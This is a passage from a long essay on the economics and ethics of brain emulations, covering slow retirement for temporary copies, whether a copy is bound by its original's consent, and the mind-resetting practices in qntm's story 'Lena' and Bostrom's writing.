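In his 2012 talk, Hanson suggested retiring spurs at perhaps a thousandth of their working speed, which is harder to reconcile with the formula. A spur that worked at 1,000 times human speed would retire at human speed. Paying for that indefinitely takes a fund of about $1,200, which is 44 times the cost of the spur's work if it worked for a day, and more than a thousand times the cost if it worked for only an hour.

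Counting hardware also shows that an employer could promise retirement at human speed to a few spurs, but not to all of them. One machine running at 1,000 times human speed gets through a thousand one-day spurs in a clock day. If they all retire at human speed, by the next morning they need as much hardware as the working machine. Retired spurs keep accumulating, and even in an economy that doubles every month, they would eventually need 44 times as much hardware as the working ones.

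### If growth slows down

In his exchange with Hanson at Econlib, Caplan calls monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that an economy growing that fast would have to overcome bottlenecks such as zoning, regulation and scarce resources at an accelerating rate. Hanson answers that people could have raised the same objection before farming or industry, and that both eventually sped up growth.

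The length of retirement depends on how many times the economy doubles before the retiree loses everything, so a slower economy wouldn't necessarily shorten it. The ratio *r* ÷ *h* is about 0.69 times that number of doublings. The table below shows what a tenth of a day's running cost would buy if the economy doubled every month, which is Hanson's rate, and if it doubled every fifteen years, which he gives as the world economy's present rate.

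| Economy doubles every | Average time until total loss | Doublings in that time | Speed, as a fraction of human speed | Expected retirement per day worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 2 years | 24 | 1/440 | 1.7 days |
| Month | 1,000 years | 12,000 | 1/440 | 2.3 years |
| 15 years | 2 years | 0.13 | 1/79,000 | 13 minutes |
| 15 years | 360 years | 24 | 1/79,000 | 1.7 days |
| 15 years | 1,000 years | 67 | 1/79,000 | 4.6 days |

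Caplan could be right about growth, and the retiree would still get its 1.7 days if the slower economy stayed stable for 360 years.

The second row is unrealistic because no economy could keep doubling every month for a thousand years. A single atom that doubled every month would become more atoms than the observable universe contains within about 23 years. Once growth falls back to something like today's rate, a retiree experiences less than five days in a thousand years of peace. A retiree could do better by reinvesting part of the return while growth is fast, but would have to live even more slowly in the meantime.

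The formula also ignores the cost of storing the mind, which doesn't fall when the mind slows down. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains why this sets a lower limit on sensible speeds. An emulation running at half speed needs half as much computing power but about the same amount of memory. Once memory is the main expense, slowing down further saves almost nothing. Hanson estimated from the relative prices of memory and computing that this happens between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. If *b* is that fraction, storage reduces the retiree's speed from *f* × *r* to *f* × *r* − *b*.

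The uncertainty in these estimates hardly matters for a retired spur, although a reader of Overcoming Bias complained that guesses with a margin of error of a million are closer to philosophy than to engineering. Even at 1/79,000 of human speed, storage would take about 8% of the retiree's income on the highest estimate and practically nothing on the middle one. The uncertainty would matter more if computing kept getting cheaper but memory did not, because *b* would then rise.

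Grace writes that at the slowest speeds, "immortality looks a lot like dying". An emulation that had run at a ten-billionth of human speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. If the emulation economy lasted a thousand years, an emulation at that speed would experience three seconds in that time.

### Why it always seems better to wait

A retiree could ask the operator to pause it and let its fund grow before it starts living on the money. On Hanson's figures, waiting a month doubles the fund and carries about a 4% risk of losing everything, so the expected length of the retirement nearly doubles. The same reasoning applies every month as long as *r* is greater than *h*, so an emulation that simply maximised the expected length of its retirement would never start it.

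Humans don't fall into this trap because they age and get impatient, while a paused emulation does neither. But the average is misleading. After ten years of waiting, fewer than one in a hundred paused retirees would still exist, and the average retirement would be enormously long only because those few could afford so much time. Most people would not give up a fairly safe weekend of retirement for a tiny chance of a trillion years.

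Waiting makes more sense for someone who wants a definite amount of life. Suppose a retired spur would be content with forty more years. If its $2.74 doubled every month, it would have the $400,000 it needs in a little over seventeen months, and roughly an even chance of surviving until then. It could then run at 1,000 times human speed and live those forty years in about two weeks of clock time, leaving little chance for anything to go wrong. This is better than slow retirement for anyone who can tolerate the risk of never waking up, but it depends on somebody being able and willing to restart the file.

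Slow retirement gives the copy some life now and lets it watch what happens and complain if the operator breaks its promise. But a copy that retires on a tenth of a day's cost in Hanson's two-year era would not finish its second full day before the era ended. Hanson says in Klein's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that he doesn't know what comes next, and that both humans and retired emulations "will care greatly" about it. Much of the value of slow retirement may be that the copy will still be around if what comes next is richer and kinder.

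### What a retiree has to trust

Overcoming Bias' *How To Not Die Soon* treats the lifespan of someone in an artificial brain as an economic question. You could live as long as you could pay for replacement parts and there was a civilization to sell them to you and protect you from predation. A retired spur has to rely on other people to hold its money honestly, move the spur to new machines as old ones fail, and keep running it after the firm that hired it has disappeared. If the operator paused it for a year and kept the money this saved, the spur would feel nothing. It could discover the fraud from a calendar, but only if the operator showed it an accurate one.

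A retiree's slowness makes political danger worse. Suppose working emulations spend a subjective year debating whether to confiscate retirement funds. At 1,000 times human speed, the debate takes less than nine hours of clock time, which a retiree running at 1/440 of human speed experiences as about 72 seconds. The retiree could set an alarm to speed it up in an emergency, but its whole fund would pay for only 2.4 hours of thinking at any speed. It would do better to have a working copy of the same person look after its interests, and Hanson does expect clans to handle their members' finances and legal liabilities. But the working copy's century-long career would last only two hours of the retiree's time, so another copy would then have to take over.

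Voting might not help much either. Hanson thinks giving each emulation one vote would work badly, but weighting votes by speed seems feasible. If every one-day spur retired on a tenth of its running cost, after a long period of monthly doubling, retired spurs would outnumber working ones by about 44,000 to one but have a tenth as many votes as working ones under speed-weighted voting.

In *The Ghosts Of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts. Ghosts in stories have little influence on the physical world, cling to old haunts and issues, rarely speak, and appear only in unusual conditions. Slow retirees would have inflexible minds, little money and low status. They would be slow to answer, and working emulations might see them only by switching to a special view. Hanson adds that they would be subjectively closer to death, since the next collapse of civilization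 is only a few of their days away. He thinks it would usually be wise to ignore them, because they wouldn't make useful allies and might sometimes do harm.

Retirees would look this way to workers, but among themselves, at the same speed, they could talk and eat dinner normally. Being ignored might even protect them. On the same assumptions as before, all the retired spurs' savings together would pay to run the working spurs for only about four days. Wrecking the pension system to take those savings would therefore bring little gain, although people have stolen from the poor for smaller gains.

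Hanson thinks workers would leave retirees alone mainly because the two groups share institutions. He told one audience that workers today could kill retired people and take their property, and that affection is not the only thing stopping them. Robbing retirees would endanger the laws and banks that also protect the workers' own property. According to Overcoming Bias' *Retiring Humans*, he gave a similar talk to about seventy retired people, and many of them still thought empathy was the only reason nobody robbed them. In Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares the problem to choosing a country to retire to. You would care more about whether the inhabitants obeyed the law than whether they shared your values, and you would be safest where they settled disputes with you under the same law they used among themselves.

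Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, applies similar reasoning to AI systems. An AI that owns property and has trading partners has much more to lose by joining a revolution than one that owns nothing. A commenter in *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101* adds that "non-retiree" is too shallow a category to hold a coalition together. Right-handed people, for example, could outvote left-handed people and take their money, but they have never organised to do it.

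The comparison with left-handers is less reassuring for emulations, because Hanson expects speed to sort them into visible classes with different status. Left-handers also vote, work and notice when someone steals from them. But every career worker in Hanson's world expects to retire, while right-handers don't expect to become left-handed. Within five weeks of clock time, today's workers will need the rules that protect today's retirees. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, and those that end after an hour have no interest in these rules, but their originals do.

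Shared institutions can also take a retiree's money legally. A legislature could tax savings, or a court could rule that a retirement contract lapses when the employer goes bankrupt. Workers could support either measure without fearing for property rights in general. A career worker planning to retire at 83 times human speed would pay nothing under a tax that fell only on very slow emulations.

Caplan disputes Hanson's argument by calculating how a small risk accumulates. Many generations of emulations pass in one human year, so if each has only a 0.5% chance of deciding to expropriate the humans, the chance of expropriation is around 40% per year. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and not a guarantee. Caplan was writing about biological humans, but his point also applies to retired copies, since both seem slow and rich to fast emulations.

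A 40% yearly chance is equivalent to about 0.0014 per day, nearly equal to *h* for an era that lasts two years. If retirees faced both dangers independently, *h* would double and the 1.7 days would shrink to about 20 hours. Caplan's figure of 0.5% is only an illustration, and it assumes the same risk in every generation, although a rule that has survived fifty generations may be safer than a new one. But he is right that the risk depends on how much fast politics happens, not on how many clock years pass. More politics therefore happens during each subjective day of a retiree that slows down to make its money last.

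### Would a very long retirement be worth having?

Suppose all these institutions last and an emulation can live for centuries. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams argues that anyone who lived that long would eventually wish they hadn't. His example comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who took an elixir of life and has been 42 years old for 300 years. She has become cold, bored and indifferent to everything. She finally refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

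Williams distinguishes desires that depend on our being alive anyway, such as wanting enough to eat, from categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. He thinks death is bad for someone who still has categorical desires, but that anyone who lived long enough would run out of them.

His argument is a dilemma. An endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it is me and the life suits the aims I have now in wanting to go on. If my character stays much the same, then eventually everything that could happen to someone like me, and mean something to me, will have happened. If my character keeps changing so that new things can interest me, I have no clear reason now to want the life of the person I become.

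John Martin Fischer replies in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams overlooks repeatable pleasures. Some things are worth doing only once or twice, perhaps because we did them to prove that we could. But people return to good meals, sex, music and prayer throughout their lives without getting tired of them, if they leave enough time in between. Fischer also thinks that Williams asks too much of an endless life, which, like an ordinary one, can be well worth living despite some dull stretches. He adds that we already look forward to our characters growing and changing over eighty years, and we don't conclude that we will be someone else in old age.

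Fischer seems right about pleasure, but he may not have answered Williams about categorical desires. Someone can enjoy every dinner and still have nothing that makes them want to be alive for the next one. Perhaps enjoying dinner is reason enough to go on living. Many contented old people appear to live this way, but their lives are too short to show whether a person could do so for 300 years.

Very little of this applies to a retired spur. Boredom depends on subjective time, and a spur that spends a thousand clock years in retirement may experience less than a week. It will also always have fresh news. If it runs at 1/440 of human speed, 14 months pass in the outside world during each of its days, and an economy that doubles monthly would grow about 20,000 times larger in that time. The spur is much more likely to be bewildered than bored. The people Thornton and colleagues surveyed cared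 most about the company of loved ones, which a spur could have only if its loved ones had slowed down with it.

Williams's argument applies much better to the career worker. If it was scanned at forty, worked for a century and then had its expected 170 years of retirement, it would die at a little over 300, close to Elina Makropulos's age. By Hanson's account, it retires because its mind has become set in its ways, which puts it on the side of the dilemma where character stays fixed and new things stop mattering. But a mind that has lost its taste for novelty may also be easier to please, and could be happy with the same forty pieces of music.

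Even someone who agrees with Williams could accept the offer, as long as they can end their life when they want to. Elina Makropulos only had to stop drinking the elixir, but a retired emulation may have to ask whoever runs the server to shut it down. At 1/440 of human speed, a request that a person could make in ten seconds would take the emulation more than an hour.

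## A temporary copy who objects to the deal

In the hotel-room sketch, the copy hears about retirement only because it refuses to work. Karnofsky wrote the sketch for readers who doubt that anyone would agree to be a temporary copy, and he chose to begin with the harder case, in which the copy ends after a day.

You only half listened when the company explained the terms. When the original appears on the video call and asks for the first half of the report, you protest that you wanted to make a copy, not be one. The original admits that one of you should have thought of that, and reads to you from the company's notes that you have a table tonight at your favourite restaurant with your favourite people. Then, according to the notes, you will go to sleep, and tomorrow your life will carry on without today's memories. You say this might still be dying. The original answers that it is no different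 from any other night's sleep, and that people are counting on you. If you refuse, you'll spend the day in the hotel and go to sleep anyway, without the dinner, and you'll both miss the deadline.

Karnofsky imagines that some people would give in at this point. If you don't, the original offers slow retirement, which costs extra, and you reply that you don't want to move. Finally, the original offers to let you stay at full speed if neither of you ever makes a temporary copy again, only permanent ones. The two of you would then have to decide who gets which job and which relationships. Karnofsky leaves the reader to choose between ending, retiring and staying.

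### Is it like a night's sleep?

The original asks the copy to suppose that a person stops existing every night on losing consciousness, and that a new person with the same body and memories gets up in the morning. Tonight would then be like any other night. But this describes sleep fairly only on the psychological view of survival, which people who believe in a continuing stream of consciousness reject. The dispute is unsettled, so a copy that accepts the deal risks its life on the psychological view being right.

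The copy could test whether the original believes that ending is like sleep by proposing a coin toss to decide which of them goes to sleep for good. By evening, each has lived one day that the other hasn't, and either could carry on the same life tomorrow without that day. The original has a small reason to refuse, because a day at home is more worth remembering than a day in a hotel. But an original who is horrified by the idea doesn't really believe the comparison to sleep.

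A better argument comes from Alice, a character in the other sketch in Karnofsky's essay, whose brain has been sliced up and scanned. She says she fears death because nobody like her would be left in the world, her plans would come to nothing, and the people who care about her would lose her. None of this happens when a copy ends while its original lives. But Alice says this after waking up on a beautiful mountainside, and her list leaves out what the copy fears, which is not waking up at all.

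*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), a paper on the interests of AI systems, makes a similar argument in more general terms. If a being's welfare consists in achieving its goals, two copies with the same goals have the same interests, and deleting one need not frustrate those interests if the other carries on. The paper makes an exception for an agent committed to the continuation of its own particular realization, meaning this running copy and not just one like it. A copy that objects to ending has probably just discovered such a commitment, so the argument is weaker for that copy than for one that doesn't object.

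### What a refusal changes

The original is wrong to say that refusing would change only the deadline. In the sketch, the copy refuses once and gets an offer of retirement, then refuses again and gets an offer of life at full speed. A copy that had listened to the company's explanation would know to turn down the first offer.

The copy has some bargaining power until it hands in its half of the report, and very little afterwards, because the original then has the report and the copy's retirement is only an expense. The copy should therefore refuse to start writing until someone independent holds the money for its retirement.

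The original's claim would be true if nobody had to offer the copy anything else. The copy's world is a hotel and a few surrounding blocks, and somebody else decides when to switch it off. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* acknowledges that whoever controls an emulation's environment could have "almost unlimited control" over it. Refusing is pointless because someone has made it so. A kidnapper can truthfully tell a captive that struggling won't help, but nobody would say the captive had therefore agreed to stay.

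Under the laws imagined in the *Digital People FAQ*, a copy would gain a great deal by refusing. Each new emulation would start with a prepaid server contract lasting until, say, 100 years after the birth of the human it came from. It would also have some money in its own bank account and know how to contact people outside. If copies of copies got the same terms, anyone who copied a forty-year-old would have to pay for sixty years in advance. At the running cost used earlier, that would be $600,000, which few people would pay to have half a report written.

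A right to refuse also needs protection, because a company could delete the copy that objected, start another from an earlier snapshot, and try a more persuasive script. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests we might consider a right to leave certain conditions permanently, backed by a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded.

### The night before and the morning after

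The copy's objection is a commitment problem. When you agree to the deal the night before, you weigh two futures, one at home with the report finished and one in the hotel. By morning, the copy faces only the future in the hotel, so it may object to a deal you were willing to make.

Suppose making no copy and missing the deadline scores 0 points. Meeting the deadline gains the original 100 points, while the copy loses 10 from doing the day's work and 40 from ending. The night before, you care equally about the original's future and the copy's, so the plan scores 100 − 10 − 40 = 50, and you order the copy.

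In the morning, the copy still cares about the original, but only 30% as much as it cares about itself. Working and then ending is now worth (0.3 × 100) − 10 − 40 = −20 to the copy. If refusing lets it live on at full speed, which we count as 0, it will refuse. If you had foreseen this, you wouldn't have ordered the copy, and you would have missed a plan that looked good to you.

The table shows how different terms change the copy's choice, assuming that retirement takes 15 points from the copy for upheaval and 10 points from the original for fees. It leaves out any trouble that a permanent twin causes the original.

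| Terms | Plan's score the night before, if the copy works | Copy works | Copy refuses | Copy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy ends whatever it does | 50 | −20 | −40 | Work |
| The copy ends if it works and stays if it refuses | 50 | −20 | 0 | Refuse |
| The copy retires if it works and stays if it refuses | 65 | 2 | 0 | Work |
| The copy ends if it works; if it refuses, it stays and the original loses 100 points of future copying | 50 | −20 | −30 | Work |
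| The copy stays whatever it does | 90 | 20 | 0 | Work |

In the sealed hotel, the copy works as long as it cares about the original more than 10% as much as it cares about itself. If the copy can refuse to work and still stay, the threshold rises to 50%. An original who controls the hotel can therefore get the report from a copy that doesn't care much about the original.

Retirement closes the gap, and on these figures it is also the better plan the night before, unless the fees exceed 25 points. The original should have offered it first. But the copy prefers retirement to refusing by only two points. If leaving its family and job took away 18 points instead of 15, the copy would refuse again.

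The ban on future temporary copies is a strange punishment, because a copy that has just refused to end probably has no wish to make temporary copies of its own. The ban deters the copy here only because the copy cares about what the original would lose. A copy that cared only 10% as much about the original as about itself would value working at −40 and refusing at −10, so it would refuse and let the original suffer the ban.

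If the copy has a right to stay whatever happens, its work is an ordinary favour, which it does because it is fond of the original. The burden falls on the original, who now has a twin for life. If having a twin makes the original worse off by more than 90 points, nobody will make the copy.

An exact copy can have different preferences from the person it came from. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, explains this with two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they want different things, because "my" refers to a different country for each. In the same way, the original and the copy each want to be the one who goes home tonight. Armstrong assumes that people can commit themselves to a future decision unless their future copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences, and he points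 out that identical selfish copies do have different preferences.

The gap would not arise for someone whose aims don't depend on who "I" is. If you only want the report finished, you will still want that in the hotel. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Shulman also shows that a selfish person has a reason to want less selfish copies. If A becomes B and C and cares equally about both, A's wishes are best served when B and C care equally about each other.

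The copy in Karnofsky's sketch complains that "I just pictured myself as the permanent one." Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, argues that someone who learns they have a duplicate should think it equally likely that they are the duplicate. A company could use this by waking both versions of a person in identical hotel rooms and asking each to agree to the deal before revealing which one is temporary. Even someone who cared only about themselves would sign, because they would have an equal chance of gaining 100 points or losing 50, an average gain of 25.

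*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) disputes a step in Elga's proof. Elga assumes that a man called Al wakes up knowing just as much about a coin toss as he did before he went to sleep. But Al used to be certain that he was Al, and now he has to consider that he may be the duplicate, so his evidence has changed. Even if the chances aren't exactly even, signing the hotel deal is worthwhile as long as the chance of being the copy is below two-thirds.

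This procedure would at least get an agreement from the copy itself, after it had come into existence, but the copy could still change its mind on learning which one it was. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of the limits of AI, describes cooperation among self-interested copies as depending on a confusion of identity that fades with time. If so, a copy that agrees in the morning may be less willing by the afternoon, which gives a company a reason to keep the jobs short.

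In the sketch, you should have asked yourself whether you would be willing to be the copy, as well as whether you wanted its help. Karnofsky thinks most people would have this conversation in their heads first, and that the company should ideally require a consultation. The company could also hold a rehearsal. With your permission, it would wake you in the hotel one morning and tell you that you were the copy, when it hadn't made one. You would remember the day afterwards, so you would know what that felt like before you next agreed to be copied.

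### Whether last night's agreement binds the copy

If a temporary copy objects to the deal, the original can reply that they both agreed to it, and the copy remembers agreeing. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson counts it as an advantage of emulations that, unlike human babies, they can agree to the "terms" of their lives before they are created. An emulation might agree, for example, to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay to live.

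IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* says that nobody can consent to their own birth, so someone who has a new digital mind's best interests at heart must consent on its behalf. The original is badly placed to consent for a temporary copy, because it has a deadline and will receive the report the copy writes.

Parfit (1984) thinks that a commitment weakens as the psychological connections between earlier and later selves weaken. The copy has slept for only one night since signing, and it is as closely connected to the person who signed as the original is, so Parfit's view gives it little basis for saying that somebody else made the promise. Parfit notes that a man who blames this morning's bank robbery on his past self can expect the answer "It was you", and the copy can expect the same answer.

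The copy has a stronger argument if it asks who can release it from the promise. Most of us think that the person who receives a promise can waive it, whatever it was. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. If you promised yourself that you would do the day's work, the copy is as much the person who received that promise as the original is, so perhaps it can waive it. The original could reply that it has inherited the promise too, and that one of two creditors can't cancel a debt owed to both.

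Parfit illustrates a promise that nobody can waive with a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates. The young man signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. In middle age he does change his mind. She may feel still bound to the young man, who is no longer there to release her.

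The original would like last night's signature to have the same force. But Beck (1989) points out in *Parfit and the Russians* that if one self can't release someone from a promise made to another self, then by the same reasoning one self can't commit another. The young Russian was giving away land that would belong to his later self, and the copy can likewise object that the original was giving away a life that would belong to the copy. Beck adds that the middle-aged Russian should keep some right to release his wife from her promise, because he still has many of the young man's memories, projects and traits. The copy has all of the original's, so by this argument its right to release the other party should be at least as strong.

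Existing law and custom also hold people to some earlier decisions about their own lives. In an advance directive, a patient records which treatments doctors should withhold if the patient can no longer decide. Suppose someone asked not to be treated for pneumonia if they developed dementia, and now has dementia but seems content. Some people think the patient's earlier values should govern, and others think doctors should do what is best for the patient now. But the copy can still decide, and a patient who can still decide is free to revoke the directive.

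Parfit's other examples don't help the original much either. You may ask a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg, and Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. In both cases, something later impairs the person's judgement. Terror might do the same to a copy with five minutes left. But Karnofsky's copy objects in the morning, after a good night's sleep, and understands its position far better than the person who half listened to the company.

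Enlistment is a stronger precedent for the original's case. A soldier who signed up last year can't resign when ordered to advance. Most people accept this because her comrades depend on her, and because an army whose soldiers could leave then would be useless. The original likewise says that people are counting on the copy. But a soldier usually risks death without being certain to die, draws her own pay, and can look forward to a discharge. A city under attack might have some claim on copies who had agreed to defend it, but a late report is a much weaker reason to hold someone to a promise to die.

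Courts won't enforce a contract to become a slave. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people who sell themselves give up the freedom that justifies letting them choose. Robert Nozick disagreed and thought a free system would let people sell themselves. A copy made for one day's work lives its whole separate life in that day, and somebody else has decided how it will spend nearly all of it, which weakens any reply the original could make that one day's work is hardly slavery. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), which is about digital duplicates in Holocaust testimony, asks whether people can revoke their consent to a duplicate, or whether, as with slavery, they can't truly consent at all.

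An ordinary contract for personal services seems a better guide than any of these. If a singer refuses to perform, an English or American court may make her pay damages, but it won't force her to sing. Similarly, a copy that broke last night's agreement could lose something, such as its claim to your old job, but nobody would have the right to make it work or to end it. However, a copy with no money couldn't pay damages, so the company would have little protection. It would have to deal only with people who were still willing in the morning, but that is probably the right outcome.

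### Family, job and savings

The original compares retirement to moving house. The copy would live among other retired people, including copies of most of the important people in its life "who have done this at one point or another." It might need a new job and would have a slightly different circle of friends.

But those friends and relatives retired at different times. At the retirement speed worked out earlier, 1/440 of human speed, a copy of your wife who retired three years ago has lived only two and a half days since then. She remembers the marriage as it was when she retired, and if you met your wife only two years ago, the copy doesn't know you.

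Karnofsky suggests in a footnote that spouses would probably need to coordinate so that their temporary copies could retire together, like the teams Hanson imagines. If you make a copy to meet a deadline, your wife has to make one the same night, even if she has no deadline herself. Somebody must pay for the second retirement. Her copy will also wake up having pictured herself as the permanent one, and if either copy refuses, the other retires alone or not at all.

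Children are harder to bring along, because the rules in the *Digital People FAQ* at first allow only adults to be copied from human brains. A retired parent running at 1/440 of human speed might still follow the original's child by video, but would see a five-year-old turn eighteen in about eleven subjective days. Gizmodo raises the question of "time-rate rights", or whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. This parent might value that right more than a longer retirement, but running in real time would cost $10,000 a year instead of about $23.

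A copy that stays at full speed can see its child every day if the original agrees. It remembers buying the house and saving the money just as the original does, so it is hard to see why the original should keep everything. But an equal split would give every copy a strong reason to refuse the deal, which would make people hesitate to order copies. If you had $200,000 in savings, a copy made to write half a report could refuse and get $100,000, enough to run it for ten years.

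*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) compares possible rules for copying artificial agents. Under one rule, a temporary copy has no account, does its task and disappears. Under another, copies belong to a lineage, whichever copy does a job gets paid for it, and a successor inherits the lineage's commitments but not its money. Planning software has no reason to mind inheriting only the commitments, but your copy would have to finish the report while remembering the savings it could no longer touch.

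A sum agreed in advance seems the fairest way to deal with the money. It should be large enough to let the copy start again, but not so large that refusing becomes a way to get rich. The FAQ describes new emulations as starting with some money of their own but doesn't give an amount.

No such sum can settle which of them stays married to the wife. Parfit notes that we can promise to help someone "and all of your later selves", and a wife who promised that before the copying may now have two husbands with an equal claim to her help. She didn't agree to have two husbands, and a contract between her husband and a copying company can hardly oblige her to love either of them. She may prefer the copy, though the original has assumed that it will stay with her.

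## A stored mind restarted for every job

The copy in Karnofsky's hotel can bargain because it knows what is going to happen to it. An employer could avoid the bargaining by storing a snapshot of someone cheerful and uninformed and restarting it for each job. "Lena" (2021), a short story by the science fiction writer qntm, published on a personal website, follows this idea over several decades. It is written as an encyclopedia entry, but qntm made up every figure in it. The story is useful here because qntm worked out in detail what the owner of such a snapshot would have reason to do.

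### What the operators tell Miguel

The entry is about MMAcevedo, a snapshot of the brain of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate. Researchers scan him in 2031, before anyone puts emulations to work on an industrial scale. He knows of no reason to be afraid, so each copy wakes up in an excellent mood and asks which experiment it will help with. People scanned in later decades know what the industry does with emulations. Their copies wake up disoriented and then panic, and operators have to put them through a "cooperation protocol" before they are useful.

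At first the biological Acevedo approves each duplicate. Other people then share the file without asking him, and American courts rule that he has no right to control it. Late in life he calls the scan his greatest mistake and wants every copy deleted. The copies don't know this, because they all start from a day in August 2031 when he was still looking forward to the experiments.

Operators have found by trial and error that it works best to tell him the date is in the second quarter of 2033. If they give an earlier date, he wonders why his surroundings are so realistic, and if they give one in the 2040s or later, he asks complicated questions about what has happened in the world. He becomes withdrawn and uncooperative if he learns that his biological self is dead. So when a job requires him to know the real date, they usually tell him that his biological self is alive, well and enjoying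 a productive retirement, though the copies themselves never get to retire.

On menial work, such as operating kitchen or warehouse machinery, Miguel starts out hesitant but performs very well. If he works a third of the time, the quality of his work drops within 200 to 300 subjective hours, and he openly revolts within another hundred. By the date of the entry, his copies have lived for more than 152 billion subjective years. If a typical run lasted 250 hours, Miguel would have woken up in a good mood more than five trillion times.

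The story's title refers to Lenna Forsen, whose picture researchers used in image-processing studies without her consent and later against her wishes, according to a reader in *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022). This MetaFilter discussion is about a follow-up essay in which qntm insists that "Lena" isn't about uploading. Another reader summarizes the point as "The uploading is far-fetched. The inhumanity is not." So the story isn't a forecast, but its economics are sound enough to check.

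### Why a fresh copy is cheaper than a rest

Suppose a two-week holiday would restore a tired Miguel. At the earlier rate of $10,000 per subjective year, running him for 250 hours costs $285 and produces about 83 hours of work, or $3.42 per hour worked. That rises to about $8 if the operator then sends him on holiday, but stays at $3.42 if the operator deletes him and restarts the snapshot, and the new copy doesn't remember being bored.

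The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning further in *Superintelligence* (2014, pp. 167–169). If emulations need sleep, it may be cheaper to erase a tired one at the end of the day and load a rested one, so many digital workers might live for only one subjective day. As with spurs, the saving comes with the loss of what the worker learned. That would be disastrous for somebody writing a book, but Bostrom thinks a trained customer service agent may only need to remember new information for twenty minutes.

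An emulation still has to learn the job before employers can copy it. Bostrom imagines a few emulations running for years without resets, with coaches and time to rest, until employers turn the best of them into templates and start millions of copies of each template every day. For longer tasks, Shulman suggests that an employer regularly save a worker's state and make copies from the moment when it was working best. If the task needs preparation, the worker prepares once and the employer takes a new snapshot afterwards. This would help with the long lawsuit that is awkward for spurs, because one lawyer could read the file and a hundred copies could then start work with it fresh in their minds.

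A company may also reset workers for reasons unrelated to sleep, such as needing fewer of them this week or having bought a better template. Bostrom adds that workers in sensitive posts would have less chance to conspire if their employer kept resetting them to an earlier state. Shulman applies the same idea to soldiers and police, who would never have time to drift from their original loyalties.

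Bostrom expects employers to prepare the stored state carefully. His typical worker remembers graduating at the top of his class, then a restorative holiday, a good night's sleep, a rousing speech and stirring music, and he is eager to start work. The thought of dying that evening doesn't trouble him much, because employers wouldn't have selected anyone whom it troubled. A fortnight's holiday costs $384 in hardware, which is less than a twentieth of a cent per copy when spread across a million copies, so an employer could afford to spend more on it.

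TophWells, a commenter on stickynotememo's post *Lena by qntm (2021)*, finds it odd that the operators in the story repeat the cooperation protocol at every start instead of running it once and saving the result. Bostrom's employers would save it. But a snapshot also preserves the gaps in the worker's knowledge. By 2075 Miguel's English is slightly out of date, and copies that have spent subjective years learning other languages are usually exhausted or rebellious. An employer who retrained a copy would have to give it another holiday before taking a new snapshot.

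### Choosing the moment and the story

A spur knows the terms of its job because it remembers agreeing to them a few hours earlier. Miguel agreed to a brain scan and some experiments. He means it when he says yes to kitchen work, but the operator has chosen which Miguel to ask and what he believes when he answers.

The worker in Bostrom's example doesn't need to believe anything false. Her employer has only chosen when to store her, and that isn't always objectionable. People put off important decisions until they have slept, and they may decide better for it. It would help to know whether she would take the job on other mornings. If she would take it on most days of the year, storing her after a holiday just makes her better at it. But if she would take it only on the morning after the holiday and the speech, the employer has picked the one morning when she was easy to persuade and restarts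 her from it for every job.

Nobody asks her in the evening, either, whether she wants to keep working. Because she is reset to the same snapshot every night, she can't think over a bad week and give notice, as a worker who goes home can. She may reach the same complaint every afternoon, and her employer never has to deal with it for more than a few hours.

Lying to a restarted worker is also much easier than lying to an ordinary one, because the operator can learn from earlier runs that the worker doesn't remember. If only one story in a hundred would persuade Miguel to take a particular job, an operator who tries 300 stories has about a 95% chance of finding one that works. At ten minutes each, the hardware for all 300 attempts costs about $57, and the operator can then use the one that worked at every start. An employer couldn't do this with an ordinary candidate, who would remember the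 earlier interviews. Miguel's agreement, though sincere, is therefore very poor evidence that the job suits him when the operator has obtained it this way.

### A worker who is happy every time

Suppose that in every run Miguel wakes up happy, enjoys the work, and stops before he gets bored. If all that matters is how his life feels to him, there is little to object to except that he might have had a longer life.

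But Miguel believes that he is helping with research in 2033, and he would like to talk to his biological self. He is actually running a kitchen decades later, for a company his original would have liked to stop. The operators lie to him because the truth would make him less willing to work. Lying to him for that reason seems enough to wrong him, however pleasant his day is. We would say that a doctor wronged a patient by enrolling them in a drug trial under a false description, even if the drug worked and the patient never found out.

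His original's change of mind also matters. In the hotel, the original wants to hold the copy to last night's agreement. Here the original has withdrawn his agreement, and the operators avoid his refusal by asking a version of him who hasn't heard the reasons for it. They could reply that each copy is a separate person who can speak for himself, but he can hardly do so if they hide from him what his original learned over forty years.

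When the worker has not been lied to, it is much harder to say what is wrong. Bostrom's worker knows he will end tonight and looks forward to the day anyway. Calling the ending a reset makes no difference to him. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* treats rolling a copy back to an earlier state as much the same as deleting the active copy, because nothing the copy has done since then survives in the restored state. How much he loses depends on the views of survival discussed earlier. The way his employer selected him partly determines how freely he chose, and it raises the wider question of whether anyone should shape minds to serve.

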